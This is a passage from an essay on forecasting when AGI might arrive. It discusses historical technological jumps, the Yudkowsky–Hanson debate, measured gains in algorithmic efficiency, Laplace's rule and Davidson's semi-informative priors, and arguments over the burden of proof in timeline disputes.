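But fusion also produced the hydrogen bomb, which may be the best example of a technology that was missing a single idea. Edward Teller had been looking for a way to build one since 1942. Early in 1951 he and Stanislaw Ulam worked out how the radiation from a fission bomb could compress and ignite fusion fuel, and the United States tested a device in November 1952, less than two years later. The idea worked so quickly because nearly everything else was ready, including fission bombs, skilled laboratories and a government willing to pay. A fusion power station has to control the reaction and keep it going at a reasonable cost, and no single idea has yet made that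 possible.

Fusion power also gives little support to confident predictions that AGI is far away. By the late 1950s physicists knew roughly what combination of temperature, density and time they had to achieve. They had something like a known path, and many of them still underestimated its length. Their mistake is a good reason to distrust someone who sees a path to AGI and promises it in five years, but it is less useful to someone who concludes that AGI must be 50 years away because they see no path.

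### Counting sudden jumps

One way to avoid selecting stories that fit a conclusion is to choose technologies before looking at their records. AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015, last substantially updated in 2020) looked for sudden jumps in 38 trends, such as the height of the tallest building and the speed of crossing the Atlantic. The researchers measured each jump by how many years early it came compared with the previous trend. Suppose a record stood at 600 units five years ago and had been rising by two units a year. If a new machine reaches 800, it has delivered 100 years of progress in five years, so the jump is 95 years.

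They called a jump "large" if it came to at least 100 years, and "robust" if the earlier trend was clear enough for the jump to stand out. Of the 38 trends, 20 had at least one jump of more than ten years, and 12 (32%) had one that was both large and robust. Only ten events produced all of the large, robust jumps, because some events affected several trends. They fall roughly into three groups:

- Somebody built something unusually big or extreme. This covers the Pyramid of Djoser, the steamship Great Eastern, the George Washington Bridge and the Paris Gun, a German cannon of the First World War. (The bridge also relied on a new theory of bridge design.)
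- A new technology became usable for a particular job. This covers the first two telegraph cables across the Atlantic, the first non-stop transatlantic flight and the first intercontinental missile.
- New science opened up new possibilities. This covers nuclear weapons and a ceramic that conducts electricity without resistance at a much higher temperature than earlier materials.

Only the last group closely resembles the idea that AGI might be one discovery away. According to *Discontinuous progress in history* (Grace, 2020), explosives had taken about a thousand years to go from half the strength of TNT to twice its strength, weight for weight, and the first nuclear weapons were about 4,500 times as strong as TNT. Grace lists several possible reasons for this jump. Fission was a new source of energy, a chain reaction needs a minimum mass of material, and the United States spent the equivalent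 of 23 billion dollars at 2018 prices. Also, by the time physicists understood that such weapons were possible, they were already worth pursuing on a huge scale. This last reason could apply to AGI too, if the missing idea arrives when companies have the money and computers to exploit it immediately.

The jump in transatlantic speed happened differently. Early aeroplanes couldn't cross the ocean, so their speed didn't count towards the record. The Wrights' 1903 machine flew at about 30 miles an hour, a speed ocean liners reached by 1909. Aeroplanes then steadily gained speed and range. When they could finally cross in 1919, years of improvement appeared in the record at once, and the average speed was about four times that of the fastest liner. Anyone following aircraft could have predicted this. So a sudden jump in a trend can be predictable, and an invention that surprised its makers may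 hardly affect the trend at first.

The 32% is roughly an upper limit on how common such jumps are, because the researchers chose trends they thought likely to contain them. The essay *a prior for technological discontinuities* counted "big" jumps in 12 of 50 technologies. It then assumed that about a third of these would meet the stricter standard, which would lower the share to 8%.

Estimates of the chance of a sudden jump in AI differ greatly depending on whether we count jumps by years or by progress. AI Impacts found about one large, robust jump per trend every thousand years. At that rate, the chance of one in AI in the next decade would be about 1%, which is in line with Anna's view. But much of the record covers ancient and medieval times, when progress was slow. Large, robust jumps supplied about 14% of all the progress in an average trend. A field that makes a century's worth of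 ordinary progress in ten years should have more chances to jump, so this share of progress is probably a better guide to AI than the rate per year. Jumps of less than a century's progress could also matter. If AGI is 20 years away at the current pace, a jump of 15 years would bring it very close.

Grace also noticed that the growth rate changed sharply in 15 of the trends, and that in 14 of those at least one such change coincided with a jump. After one jet-powered car, for example, the annual rise in the land speed record went from 1.8 miles an hour to 164. She warned that this was a quick observation that needed checking. If it holds, forecasters should be less willing to extrapolate the old trend after a jump.

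Two of the trends concerned AI, and neither contained a jump equal to ten years of progress. The rating of the best chess program rose so smoothly between 1984 and 2018 that a result four years ahead of the trend stands out. The other trend was the error rate in labelling pictures. In 2012 a neural network called AlexNet won the main competition by a wide margin and started the modern boom in AI, but it was only a few years ahead of a trend based on two years of data. AlexNet mattered so much because of what researchers later did with its method, so smooth scores are weak evidence that no important idea has arrived.

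### Rival readings of history

*Making AI Inevitable* (2025), by the Georgetown political scientists Fisher and Severini, argues that disputes about AGI are mostly disputes about history. They divide the participants into "transformationalists", who think AI will soon transform society, and "skeptics", who don't. In their account, each side needs both technical knowledge and answers to three questions that science can't settle: whether a machine can be intelligent and whether we could tell, how far ahead anyone can sensibly predict technology, and whether technological progress will speed up, stay steady or slow down.

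They treat the third question as a race between innovations and bottlenecks, the obstacles that hold up progress. If bottlenecks multiply faster than innovations, technology stagnates. If the two keep pace, progress is steady. If innovations multiply faster, each makes the next one easier and progress keeps accelerating. The inventor Ray Kurzweil expects this last case, because he thinks that each technology levels off but is always replaced by one that improves faster. His long-standing critic Theodore Modis thinks that all growth eventually levels off in an S-shaped curve.

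People have made wrong predictions with both kinds of curve. In 1909 the historian Henry Adams extrapolated from the growth of coal use and predicted that progress would become a straight line to infinity by 2025 at the latest. In 2005 Modis fitted an S-curve to American internet use and expected it to level off at around 72%, but it is now about 92%. In each case, the choice of curve largely determined the prediction.

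The economic evidence that Fisher and Severini cite is more substantial. Nicholas Bloom and three other economists estimated in 2020 that research productivity halves about every 13 years, so it takes ever more researchers to keep up the same rate of progress. This is a real reason to expect that the missing ideas will take a lot of work to find. It doesn't show that they will come slowly, because the number of people and computers devoted to AI has grown much faster than research productivity has fallen.

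Fisher and Severini conclude that transformationalists have the harder case to make, because they must show that machine intelligence is possible, that the long-run pattern of history will continue, and that progress will stay exponential. That may be fair to Kurzweil, but someone who says only that AGI could be one idea away needs to show only the first. Teller and Ulam's idea, for example, didn't depend on any law of accelerating progress. The strongest skeptics in the paper hold that nobody can make meaningful long-term predictions about technology. If they are right, a confident prediction that AGI still won't exist in 2060 has no better basis than Kurzweil's predictions.

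### Does AI advance by large ideas or small ones?

Researchers can at least study how AI itself has improved, even if history in general may not settle much. In 2008 Yudkowsky and the economist Robin Hanson debated on the blog Overcoming Bias whether a single AI project could suddenly outgrow the rest of the world. The answer depended largely on how "lumpy" innovation is, meaning whether most of the gains come from a few big insights or from many small improvements.

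Hanson thought major technologies came mostly from small ideas. He argued that economies grow because thousands of firms make minor improvements and copy each other's, and he saw no reason for AI to be different. He also expected a capable mind to need a vast stock of knowledge and skills, which no clever design could replace. Yudkowsky answered, much as Deutsch did, by pointing to the small difference between humans and chimpanzees. People can build nuclear reactors even though evolution never gave them a special module for nuclear engineering, so he thought a few insights into the design of a mind might produce many abilities at once. Hanson replied that the human advantage came largely from culture, which lets each generation build on the discoveries of the last.

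Hanson later pointed to citations as a measure of lumpiness. In 2008 the physicist Filippo Radicchi and two colleagues found that citations follow nearly the same distribution in very different fields, after adjusting for each field's average. On the curve they fitted, the top 1% of papers get about 12% of the citations and the top 10% get about 44%, so citations are spread unevenly but no handful of papers dominates. If AI is like other sciences, a single paper that supplies most of what AGI needs would be very unusual. But citations measure credit, not usefulness, and a paper with ten times the citations of another may have been a thousand times as useful.

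Later events give some support to both Yudkowsky and Hanson. In 2017 AlphaGo Zero learned Go without studying human games, and within three days it was strong enough to win 100 games to nil against the version that had defeated the champion Lee Sedol. Yudkowsky took this as evidence that a simple design could replace a great deal of accumulated knowledge. Hanson objected that it was one board game. Large language models then gained a wide range of skills from one general design, which fits Yudkowsky's view. But Hanson's view is supported by how much human writing they needed to learn from, and by the fact that several companies have stayed fairly close to each other.

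Since 2020 researchers have tried to measure the gains directly by asking how much less computing power a newer method needs to match an older result. Danny Hernandez and Tom Brown of OpenAI found that the computing power needed to match AlexNet fell by a factor of 44 between 2012 and 2019, halving every 16 months.

Anson Ho and colleagues compared more than 200 language model results from 2012 to 2023. They estimated in 2024 that the computing power needed for a given performance had halved about every eight months, with a plausible range of five to 14 months. But they attributed most of the improvement in performance, between 60% and 95%, to more computing power. They judged that switching to the transformer was worth as much as multiplying computing power by between 3 and 46. Later researchers put the total gain from better algorithms in these years at about 22,000 times. Counted in doublings,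 the transformer would account for between a tenth and two fifths of that gain. On these figures it was the biggest single step, but much of the progress came from other improvements.

Hans Gundlach and colleagues at MIT challenged that picture in 2025. They removed the main improvements of the period from small language models one by one and measured how much efficiency each had added. Together, these improvements raised efficiency less than tenfold. Other improvements from the literature multiplied that gain by less than ten, so the total was less than 100-fold, far below 22,000-fold.

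Gundlach and colleagues found most of the missing gain when they trained models of different sizes. The transformer's advantage over the earlier standard design, the LSTM (which reads a text one word at a time), grew with the amount of computing. Suppose a new design is twice as efficient as the old one in a small experiment, and its advantage doubles whenever the budget rises tenfold. With a million times the budget, it will be 128 times as efficient. Allowing for this effect, they could explain a gain of nearly 7,000 times, more than half of it from replacing LSTMs with transformers. For the largest budgets of 2025, they attributed about nine tenths of the gain to the transformer and one other change, a better balance between the size of a model and the amount of text it learns from.

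These last figures are extrapolations, because nobody has spent the money to train a giant LSTM. If they are roughly right, large ideas have mattered more in AI than Hanson expected, but mainly when combined with huge amounts of computing power. That makes them hard to recognise early. "Attention Is All You Need", the Google paper that introduced the transformer in June 2017, tested it mainly on translation, and OpenAI did not release ChatGPT until five years later. If AGI does need one more idea, that idea may already be published but look like a modest improvement at the scale its inventors could afford to test.

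## How likely is AGI soon if nobody knows how many ideas are missing?

The claim that AGI could be one idea away describes only a possibility. To compare it with a forecast, we need to know how likely it is that only one idea is missing and how often such ideas turn up. Nobody knows either, but we can work out what someone has to believe about them to be confident that AGI is far away.

### Rolling a twenty-sided die

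Suppose somebody rolls a twenty-sided die once a year, and AGI arrives the first time it lands on 20. The hazard rate is the chance that an event happens in the next year, given that it hasn't happened yet. Here it is always 1 in 20, or 5%. The average wait is 20 years, but the chance of AGI within ten years is about 40%, because the chance of ten failures in a row is 0.95^10, or about 60%.

Past failures don't change the odds of the next roll. Someone who has failed 30 times should still expect to wait 20 years, even if their next roll will succeed. Even the night before AGI arrives, the best estimate of the wait is the same as it was at the start. This is a mathematical version of Yudkowsky's point about seeing no path.

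Anna, the forecaster with the narrow timeline, also expects to wait about 20 years, but she gives AGI only a 0.5% chance within ten. Her forecast implies a hazard rate that stays near zero for most of the 2030s and then climbs steeply. That would make sense if researchers, like house builders, were working through a list of steps and knew roughly how long each would take, but it makes much less sense if she expects a long wait because nobody knows how to build AGI.

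### One, three or ten missing ideas

A simple model assumes that the ideas AGI needs turn up at random, on average once every ten years, and that AGI arrives with the last of them. The number that turn up in the next ten years follows a Poisson distribution, the standard formula for counting random events. The chance of exactly *k* ideas is 1 ÷ (e × *k*!), where e is about 2.718 and *k*! means 1 × 2 × … × *k*. This gives a 37% chance of no ideas, 37% of one, 18% of two and 8% of three or more.

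So the chance of AGI within ten years is 63% if one idea is missing, 8% if three are missing, and about one in nine million if ten are missing. Someone who finds these three possibilities equally likely should average the three chances, which gives about 24%.

Nearly nine tenths of that 24% comes from the possibility that only one idea is missing, so it is easy to go wrong by settling on a best guess first. The average number of missing ideas in the example is between four and five. Someone who rounded that to five before calculating would get 0.4%, about 65 times too low, because they would have left out the possibility that only one is missing.

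Suppose the only alternatives are one missing idea and ten. The ten-idea case adds practically nothing to the forecast, so the forecast is 63% of the probability the person gives to one. A forecast below 5% requires that probability to be less than 8%, and Anna's 0.5% requires less than 1%. A person who has studied how AI improves might reasonably go that low because they think large ideas are rarely enough on their own. But being more than 92% sure that one idea won't be enough requires a reason like that, and failing to see the missing idea doesn't provide one.

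The arrival rate matters just as much:

| Needed ideas arrive on average once in | One missing | Three missing | Ten missing | Equal weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 years | 99% | 88% | 3% | 63% |
| 5 years | 86% | 32% | 0.005% | 40% |
| 10 years | 63% | 8% | practically zero | 24% |
| 20 years | 39% | 1.4% | practically zero | 14% |
| 50 years | 18% | 0.1% | practically zero | 6% |
| 100 years | 10% | 0.02% | practically zero | 3% |

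*Chance of AGI within ten years.*

With equal weights, the forecast drops below 5% once the average gap between ideas exceeds about 60 years. Somebody who agrees with Deutsch can probably make a better case for a long timeline by arguing that the gaps are long. If the missing idea has to be among the best anyone has ever had, ideas like it may come only once a century. Even someone certain that only one idea is missing would then give it just a 10% chance of arriving within ten years.

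The two numbers also depend on each other, because what counts as one idea is partly a matter of taste. The average wait for AGI is ten years whether it needs one large idea, of a kind that arrives every ten years on average, or ten small ones that arrive about once a year. The chance of AGI within ten years is also similar, at 63% and 54%, but the chance within five years is 39% with one large idea and only 3% with ten small ones. Someone who thinks AGI needs many small ideas therefore has a good reason to doubt that it will arrive very early, but still has to show that the ideas come slowly before concluding that it is decades away.

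Finally, researchers may be able to work on the missing ideas at the same time. If three separate groups each look for a different idea, and each takes ten years on average, each has a 63% chance of succeeding within ten years. The chance that all three do is 63% × 63% × 63%, or 25%, instead of the 8% for finding the ideas one after another. For ten ideas and ten groups, it is 1%. Working in parallel raises the equal-weights forecast from 24% to 30%.

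### How years without AGI change the weights

If ten years pass without AGI, it becomes less likely that only one idea was missing, because in that case AGI had a 63% chance of arriving by then. Someone who started with equal weights on one, three and ten missing ideas would now give them 16%, 40% and 44%. These figures come from multiplying each starting weight by the chance of seeing no AGI for ten years (37%, 92% and almost 100%), then scaling the results to add up to 100%.

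After ten years without AGI, the forecast for the following ten years falls only from 24% to 21%, and after another ten years without AGI it is still 19%. If three ideas were missing at the start, there is a 60% chance that at least one of them was found during the first ten years, even if nobody recognised it as a step towards AGI. In the three-idea case, this possible progress raises the chance of success in the next ten years from 8% to 26%, which offsets most of the drop we might otherwise expect in the overall forecast.

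The forecast falls faster if the only possibilities are one missing idea and ten. Someone who thought these equally likely would start at 32% and drop to 17% after ten years without AGI and 8% after 20. Even so, they would take about 25 years to reach 5%.

### Laplace's rule

All these calculations assume that we know the arrival rate. The French mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace worked out a method for when we don't. He asked how sure someone should be that the sun will rise tomorrow if all they know is that it has risen every day so far. His rule of succession treats each day as a trial with the same unknown chance of success, and starts by assuming that every value from 0% to 100% is equally likely.

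If something has never happened in *n* trials, the rule gives it a 1 ÷ (*n* + 2) chance of happening on the next one. Epoch AI's *Grokking “Semi-informative priors over AI timelines”* (2022) explains the 2 as two imaginary observations, one success and one failure, which we add because we know that both are possible. Without them, the rule would give anything that has never happened a zero chance of happening.

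People usually date the field of AI to a workshop at Dartmouth College in 1956. By a demanding definition of AGI, such as the one in OpenAI's charter, researchers have therefore failed to build it for 70 years. Under Laplace's rule, their chance of succeeding next year is 1 in 72. The chance that they fail for another ten years is 71/72 × 72/73 × … × 80/81, which simplifies to 71/81. The chance that they succeed within ten years is therefore 10/81, or about 12%.

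Tom Davidson's 2021 report for Open Philanthropy, *Semi-Informative Priors Over AI Timelines*, found two problems with this method. First, it would have been far too optimistic at the start. In 1956 it would have given AGI a 50% chance within a year and a 91% chance within ten, although ambitious research projects almost never succeed so quickly. Second, its early forecasts depend on an arbitrary choice of how long each trial lasts. If each trial lasts two years instead of one, the chance of AGI within the first ten years falls to 83%, and if each lasts a month, it rises to 99%.

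The choice of unit now hardly matters. After 840 failed months, the rule gives a 12.5% chance of AGI in the next 120, almost the same as when we count in years. The rule's excessive optimism still matters, because it treats the 70 failed years as our only reason to doubt that AGI will arrive next year, when we would have had good reasons to doubt it before anyone tried.

Davidson therefore replaced the 50% with a lower chance of success in the first year. If that chance is 1 in *N* and the rest of the calculation stays the same, the chance of success in the year after *n* failures is 1 ÷ (*N* + *n*). With a first-year chance of 1 in 300, the chance for 2027 is 1 in 370 and the chance for the next ten years is 10/379, or about 2.6%.

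| Chance of AGI in the first year | Wait for a 50% chance of AGI, as seen in 1956 | Chance in the ten years after 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 2 (Laplace) | 1 year | 12% |
| 1 in 50 | 49 years | 7.8% |
| 1 in 100 | 99 years | 5.6% |
| 1 in 300 | 299 years | 2.6% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 999 years | 0.9% |

To reach Anna's 0.5% by this method, a person would have to set the first-year chance at about 1 in 1,900, which means thinking that a well-informed observer in 1956 should have expected AGI to take about 1,900 years. The failures since then lower that chance only to 1 in 1,970, because somebody who never expected quick success learns little from not seeing it. Davidson likewise concluded that the long record of failure is a good argument against being confident of AGI very soon but a poor one for ruling it out.

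### Davidson's four inputs

His full method has four inputs:

- The first-trial probability is the chance of success on the first attempt, judged before anyone has tried.
- The number of virtual successes controls how fast failures lower the estimate. With a first-year chance of 1 in 100 and one virtual success, 100 failures lower the chance to 1 in 200. With ten virtual successes, they lower it only to 1 in 110.
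- The start date determines which failures count. The usual choice is 1956, but someone might choose 2000, when computers roughly as powerful as a brain first became affordable by his estimate.
- The definition of a trial can be a calendar year, a 1% increase in the total amount of research ever done on AI, or a 1% increase in the computing power behind the largest AI system.

The first-trial probability affects the answer most and is the hardest to estimate. To estimate it, Davidson listed 11 ambitious goals that serious scientific fields had achieved, which took a median of 75 years. After adjusting for having picked successes, he gave AGI a 25% chance within its first 100 years of effort, which corresponds to 1 in 300 for the first year. He also used the history of mathematics, where an unsolved conjecture has about a 1 in 170 chance of being solved in a given year. But he doubted that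 proving a theorem was much like building AGI, and he called all his arguments of this kind fairly weak. He settled on a range from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100, with 1 in 300 as his central figure.

Anyone choosing a first-trial probability now already knows that AGI didn't arrive in the early decades, and may pick a low one partly for that reason. If they then lower it again for the failed years, they count the same evidence twice and their estimate is too low.

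Davidson counted trials in calendar years from 1956 and got a 4% chance of AGI by the end of 2036, given none by the end of 2020. Counting them in research effort instead raised the chance to 8%, and counting them in computing power raised it to 15%, because both were growing quickly and so each year contained more trials. He combined the three, gave a 10% starting weight to the possibility that AGI is impossible, and got 8%. The assumptions he considered extreme gave 1% at the low end and 18% at the high end.

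These figures are out of date because they rest on forecasts from 2021 of how many people would work on AI and how much money companies would spend on computing. Anyone using the method today would have to replace those forecasts. But the results still show that even a very long timeline doesn't have to be a confident one. Epoch AI calculated that the model implied about a 6% chance of AGI before 2030 and a median date after 2100. That median is more than half a century later than Anna's, yet the model's probability for the first ten years is about 12 times hers.

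A later start date raises the estimate. Laplace's rule gives a 12% chance for the next ten years if the count starts in 1956, but 10/37, or 27%, if it starts in 2000. The second figure is close to the 29% of Ben, the forecaster with the broad timeline. Someone who thinks nobody had a serious chance before computers became powerful enough can therefore dismiss most of the failures. One argument for an earlier start is that people have wanted machines to do their work for thousands of years. Davidson tried starting in 5000 BC, counting ancient years for much less than modern ones because technology progressed so slowly then. This added 139 to 220 trials and gave chances of about 1% to 7%.

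### When will a path appear?

Eight years before Davidson's report, Benja Fallenstein and Alex Mennen wrote a working paper called "Predicting AGI: What can we say when we know so little?" Fallenstein was a research associate at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which Yudkowsky co-founded, and Mennen was at the University of California, Berkeley. According to MIRI's *New Paper* (2013), they tried to predict when people would have a clear idea of how much more progress AGI needs, rather than when AGI would arrive. They compared this to predicting when an aeroplane will start taxiing to the runway before take-off.

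They argued that this waiting time follows a Pareto distribution. If *t* years have already passed, the chance of waiting at least another *s* years is *t* ÷ (*t* + *s*), raised to some power. Davidson points out that Laplace's rule approaches this formula with a power of 1 as the trials get shorter. For example, if the power is 1, the wait began in 1956, and there is still no clear path after 70 years, the chance that one appears within the next ten years is 1 − 70/80, or 12.5%. There is an even chance that it takes more than another 70 years, and a one in ten chance that it takes more than another 630.

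A Pareto distribution therefore puts a lot of probability on both early and very late dates. Fallenstein and Mennen concluded that people who use one should emphasize short-term strategies much more than if they used a bell curve with the same median.

Davidson credits them with another objection to bell curves, which is that the chance of success in the next year keeps rising the longer we fail. Under Anna's curve, if 2056 ended without AGI, ten years after her median, she would have to give it a better than even chance of arriving in 2057. Most people in her position would instead conclude that they had misjudged the problem. With a Pareto distribution, the chance of success in the next year falls the longer we fail, which is more sensible for someone who doesn't know how hard the task is.

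The Pareto distribution is less sensible early in a project. With a power of 1, it gives a project that has failed for one year a 50% chance of success in the next year, and a project that has failed for 30 years a 50% chance in the next 30. Davidson objected that the high early estimate repeats the mistake in Laplace's rule, since we usually know from the start that an ambitious project will take more than a couple of years. He accepted the Pareto form for projects that have already taken much longer than expected.

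If researchers found a path to AGI, how soon AGI followed would depend on the path's length. Yudkowsky expected people to understand what was missing only when they had nearly solved the problem, in which case AGI would follow soon after. But the gap could also be long, as it has been for fusion power, where physicists have had a rough path for more than 60 years.

### Research is not a series of equal trials

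An obvious objection to all of these models is that they wrongly assume a constant chance of success each year. Researchers build on earlier work, so nobody could have built AGI in 1957, and the chance of success must have grown as computers and methods improved.

Davidson agreed that it was false and tested how much difference it made. He built a model in which researchers must complete several steps in order, each of unknown difficulty. In this model, the yearly chance of AGI starts close to zero, rises for some decades and then slowly declines. He chose the inputs so that both models gave the same chance of AGI within the first 100 years. After about 50 years, the two models' estimates of the chance of AGI in the next year differed by less than a factor of two.

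They come so close because the stepwise model includes no information about how many steps researchers have already completed. Once enough time has passed to finish most of the steps, only one may be left. Davidson also tried a version in which the parts of AGI could be solved in any order. With calendar years as trials and a first-year chance equivalent to 1 in 300, dividing AGI into two parts raised his estimate for 2036 from 4.2% to 5.4%, and dividing it into 100 parts raised it to 6.9%. The estimate rises because less of the probability falls in the early years, when success was nearly impossible. He examined only a few models of this type, so others could differ more.

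The objection has more force against the models' omission of any information about what AI systems can do. Davidson thought in 2021 that this omission made his near-term estimates too high, because the best systems were nowhere near AGI. When he assumed that AGI would not arrive before the end of 2025, his estimate for 2036 fell from 8% to 4.6%. Today the same omission could make such estimates too low, because they would be the same even if current systems were close to AGI.

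The answer changes dramatically if somebody knows that several parts are still missing. Davidson calculated what happens if each part is a separate problem that researchers have failed to solve since 1956, using Laplace's rule for each:

| Parts still missing in 2020 | One | Two | Three | Four | Five |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of AGI by 2036 | 20% | 4% | 0.8% | 0.2% | 0.03% |
| Chance of AGI by 2120 | 61% | 37% | 22% | 14% | 8% |

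Three missing parts are enough to bring the chance of AGI by 2036 below 1%, so this is one way to justify a confident long timeline. But the calculation assumes that the parts are independent. If AGI had 1,000 parts and researchers had already solved 997 of them, the table would still give 0.8% for the last three, even though that success would be evidence about how hard the rest are. To rely on these figures, a person would have to know that several parts are missing and that solving one would do little to help with the others.

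## Who has to show a path, and who bears the burden of proof?

Each side of the dispute asks the other for a known path to AGI, meaning a list of the remaining steps that is good enough to estimate how long they will take. Each also tends to assume that it is right by default if the other has no answer.

### Two demands for a known path

In his 2017 essay, *There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence*, Yudkowsky asked people who predict that AGI is far away to name the missing pieces and explain how long each will take. Others who distrust long timelines make the same demand. People who distrust short timelines want to know how engineers will build AGI, and they assume that it won't arrive until somebody can explain this. Yudkowsky found this view in articles by leading machine-learning researchers who, by his summary, would believe AGI was imminent once they personally saw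 how to build it with their current tools, once their work stopped feeling difficult, or once an AI struck them as smart in ways that still seemed magical.

It is reasonable for a doubter to ask how anyone could build AGI by 2030, and for an enthusiast to ask which pieces are missing, but drawing a conclusion from the lack of a good answer requires an assumption about the path to AGI. If the doubter concludes that nobody will build AGI by 2030, they are assuming that somebody could already describe how to do it if it were going to happen by then. That means the last big idea would have to come years before the finished system. An enthusiast who concludes that AGI will arrive by 2030 is assuming that any piece nobody can name either doesn't exist or will be found quickly.

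It is easier to show that AGI is at least ten years away than to show that it will arrive within ten years. As with a crewed journey to the nearest star, one unavoidable step that takes at least ten years is enough to show that AGI is that far away. Showing that AGI will arrive sooner requires a complete list of steps and good reason to think that people will finish them all in time. Suppose five groups work on five steps at once, and each has an independent 80% chance of finishing within ten years. The chance that all five finish is only 33%. For a 90% chance of AGI within ten years, each group would need about a 98% chance of finishing.

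The single slow step that would support a long timeline is hard to find. We can usually put a minimum time only on physical work, such as building a chip factory or a power station. A missing idea has no minimum, because somebody could have it today. People who predict that AGI is far away therefore need to identify something slow that must come after the idea, or give good evidence that such ideas are rare.

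Ben, who gives AGI a 29% chance within ten years, doesn't have to show a path to it, because he doesn't claim to know whether the path is short or long. He does have to give a reason for choosing 29%, and "nobody knows" isn't enough, because it would support 3% just as well.

### The antigravity objection

Suppose somebody says that antigravity, a device that cancels an object's weight, could be one idea away. Nobody can examine the missing idea, list the missing pieces or say how hard they are to get. Physicists see no path to it, but Wilbur Wright saw no path to powered flight in 1901. If this reasoning shows that we shouldn't be confident that AGI is far away, it seems to show the same about antigravity. Yet almost everybody is confident, and rightly so, that antigravity won't arrive in the next ten years. On this view, "you can't rule it out" is an argument from ignorance, which treats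 the lack of evidence against a claim as evidence for it.

One reply is that human brains prove that general intelligence is possible. A brain weighs about 1.4 kilograms, uses about 20 watts and consists of ordinary atoms. Nobody has a comparable example of antigravity. In 2023 physicists at CERN released antihydrogen atoms, which a few people had speculated might fall upwards, and the atoms fell down. If antigravity has a one in 10,000 chance of being possible, its chance of arriving within ten years can't be higher than that. The chance of AGI has no such limit, at least for people who accept Deutsch's argument that a computer could do whatever a brain does.

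But knowing that something is possible doesn't tell us when it will arrive. *The Basic Argument for AI Safety* begins with the premise that artificial superintelligence, meaning AI well beyond human ability, is just a matter of time because nothing in principle prevents it. People could always see from birds that something heavier than air could fly, but the Wright brothers didn't make their first powered flight until 1903.

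Another reply is that AI research has far more money behind it. NASA spent about 1.2 million dollars in total on a programme on speculative methods of propulsion, which ran from 1996 to 2002. Companies now spend hundreds of billions of dollars a year on AI. More people trying more ideas should find the missing one sooner, provided they look in roughly the right place. Deutsch would say that they don't, because he thinks progress in AI is not progress in AGI. The reply is also somewhat circular. Investors spend the money partly because they expect AGI soon, so citing the spending as a reason to expect AGI soon is to some extent citing the investors' opinion.

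The remaining reply is that AI is making measurable progress. No antigravity device has ever reliably made anything even slightly lighter, whereas AI systems do better every year on tests of mathematics, programming and much else. This is probably the strongest of the replies, but we can't work out when AGI will arrive from the rate of progress unless we also know how much more is needed. In *Toby Ord on where AGI timelines go wrong*, Ord lists extrapolating a trend with no clear finish line as a mistake.

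All three replies also apply to fusion power. The sun proves that fusion is possible, governments have spent billions of dollars on it, and reactors have improved enormously since the 1950s. Fusion power still hasn't arrived, but it would be rash to rule it out within the next ten years. The replies therefore show that AGI is more like fusion power than antigravity, which justifies taking an early date seriously but doesn't make one likely.

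Someone who cites brains, budgets or test scores is no longer arguing from ignorance, because these are all evidence about AI. The antigravity objection does work against anyone whose only reason for taking near-term AGI seriously is that nobody knows how to build it.

### Claims that sound too wild

Holden Karnofsky, then co-chief executive of Open Philanthropy, considered a broader version of the objection in *Forecasting transformative AI* (2021). He wrote that a common reaction to his forecasts was that such a wild claim needs extremely good arguments, and that this had been his own first reaction too.

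He suggested that people who react this way usually have in mind a simple way of looking at the question that makes the claim very unlikely. If a founder says their startup will be the next Google, for example, we think of the huge number of startups that weren't. This gives us a prior, the probability we assign before looking at the specific evidence. The founder then has to show what makes this startup different. The size of the burden of proof therefore depends on which prior we choose, and Karnofsky tried several.

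He gave a 15% to 30% chance that this is the most important century in history, meaning the one that decides what becomes of civilisation. The harshest prior treats this century as a random one. If humanity has between 1,000 and 100,000 centuries in total, that gives it at most a one in 1,000 chance of being the most important. He argued that one in 1,000 was a fair starting point, and admitted that it was still about 100 times lower than his own estimate.

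To raise the probability that this century is the most important one from one in 1,000 to 15%, he would need evidence about 180 times as likely if that claim is true as if it is false. He offered several signs that our time is unusual, including that the world economy has grown more in the past two centuries than in all earlier history. But he didn't estimate how strong this evidence was, so it is hard to tell whether he met the burden of proof.

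The burden is much lighter if we start from Davidson's semi-informative priors, which use almost no information about AI itself:

| Arrival by | Davidson's central estimate | Karnofsky's estimate | Strength of evidence needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2036 | 8% | more than 10% | at least 1.3 |
| 2060 | 13% | about 50% | about 7 |
| 2100 | 20% | about 67% | about 8 |

The last column gives how many times likelier the extra evidence must be if the forecast is true than if it is false. Karnofsky wrote that Davidson's figures were not much lower than his own. That was right for 2036 but generous for the later dates. Even so, a factor of seven or eight is not an enormous burden. A medical test that detects 90% of cases and gives a false alarm for 5% of healthy people has a factor of 18. (Davidson was estimating AGI and Karnofsky a form of transformative AI, which could come earlier, so the true gap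 may be smaller still.)

A prior based on economic growth counts more heavily against early dates. The world economy has grown by a few percent a year for about two centuries, while the AI Karnofsky had in mind might make it grow by 100% a year or more. He replied that growth has mostly accelerated over history as a whole, and that one extrapolation of this longer trend reaches explosive growth between 2043 and 2065. As with Adams and Modis, the forecast depends a good deal on which part of the curve one extends. Karnofsky conceded that recent steady growth made him especially doubtful about forecasts of transformative AI by 2036.

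His most general complaint was that such objections apply to too many claims. Some people, at some time, presumably do live in the most important century, and if they habitually dismissed wild claims, they would wrongly conclude that they didn't. But a habit that fails in one century out of 1,000 is still reliable. His complaint works best against people who won't look at the evidence at all, since anyone who starts with a low prior and lets the evidence raise it can avoid the mistake.

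### From "we have no idea" to "it will be fine"

In March 2023 the economist Tyler Cowen wrote an essay on his blog, Marginal Revolution, about whether AI might wipe out humanity. The Free Press reprinted it as *There Is No Turning Back on AI*. Cowen argued that nobody can foresee the long-term effects of AI, just as nobody at the beginning of the printing press or of fossil fuels had much idea what changes they would bring. He therefore recommended "radical agnosticism", the view that every specific scenario is fairly unlikely. He considered human extinction a distant possibility, like every other future one might imagine, and concluded that we should go ahead with AI.

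In his reply, *MR Tries The Safe Uncertainty Fallacy*, the blogger Scott Alexander defined the fallacy as reasoning that a situation will be fine because it is completely uncertain. He wrote that people had argued this way about AI timelines for years, but that when you have no idea when something will happen, it sometimes happens soon.

Alexander considered stronger versions of what Cowen might have meant and rejected each one. One was that few things have ever threatened to kill everyone, so AI probably won't. Alexander objected that this depends on what AI is compared with. Humanity has survived about 100 major inventions since the start of agriculture, but by his count each more intelligent human species wiped out the one before it. Another version was that extinction is only one of 100 possible futures, so it has a 1% chance. Alexander responded with the example of a 100-mile-long alien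 starship approaching Earth. Listing dozens of harmless reasons for its visit wouldn't make the ship any safer.

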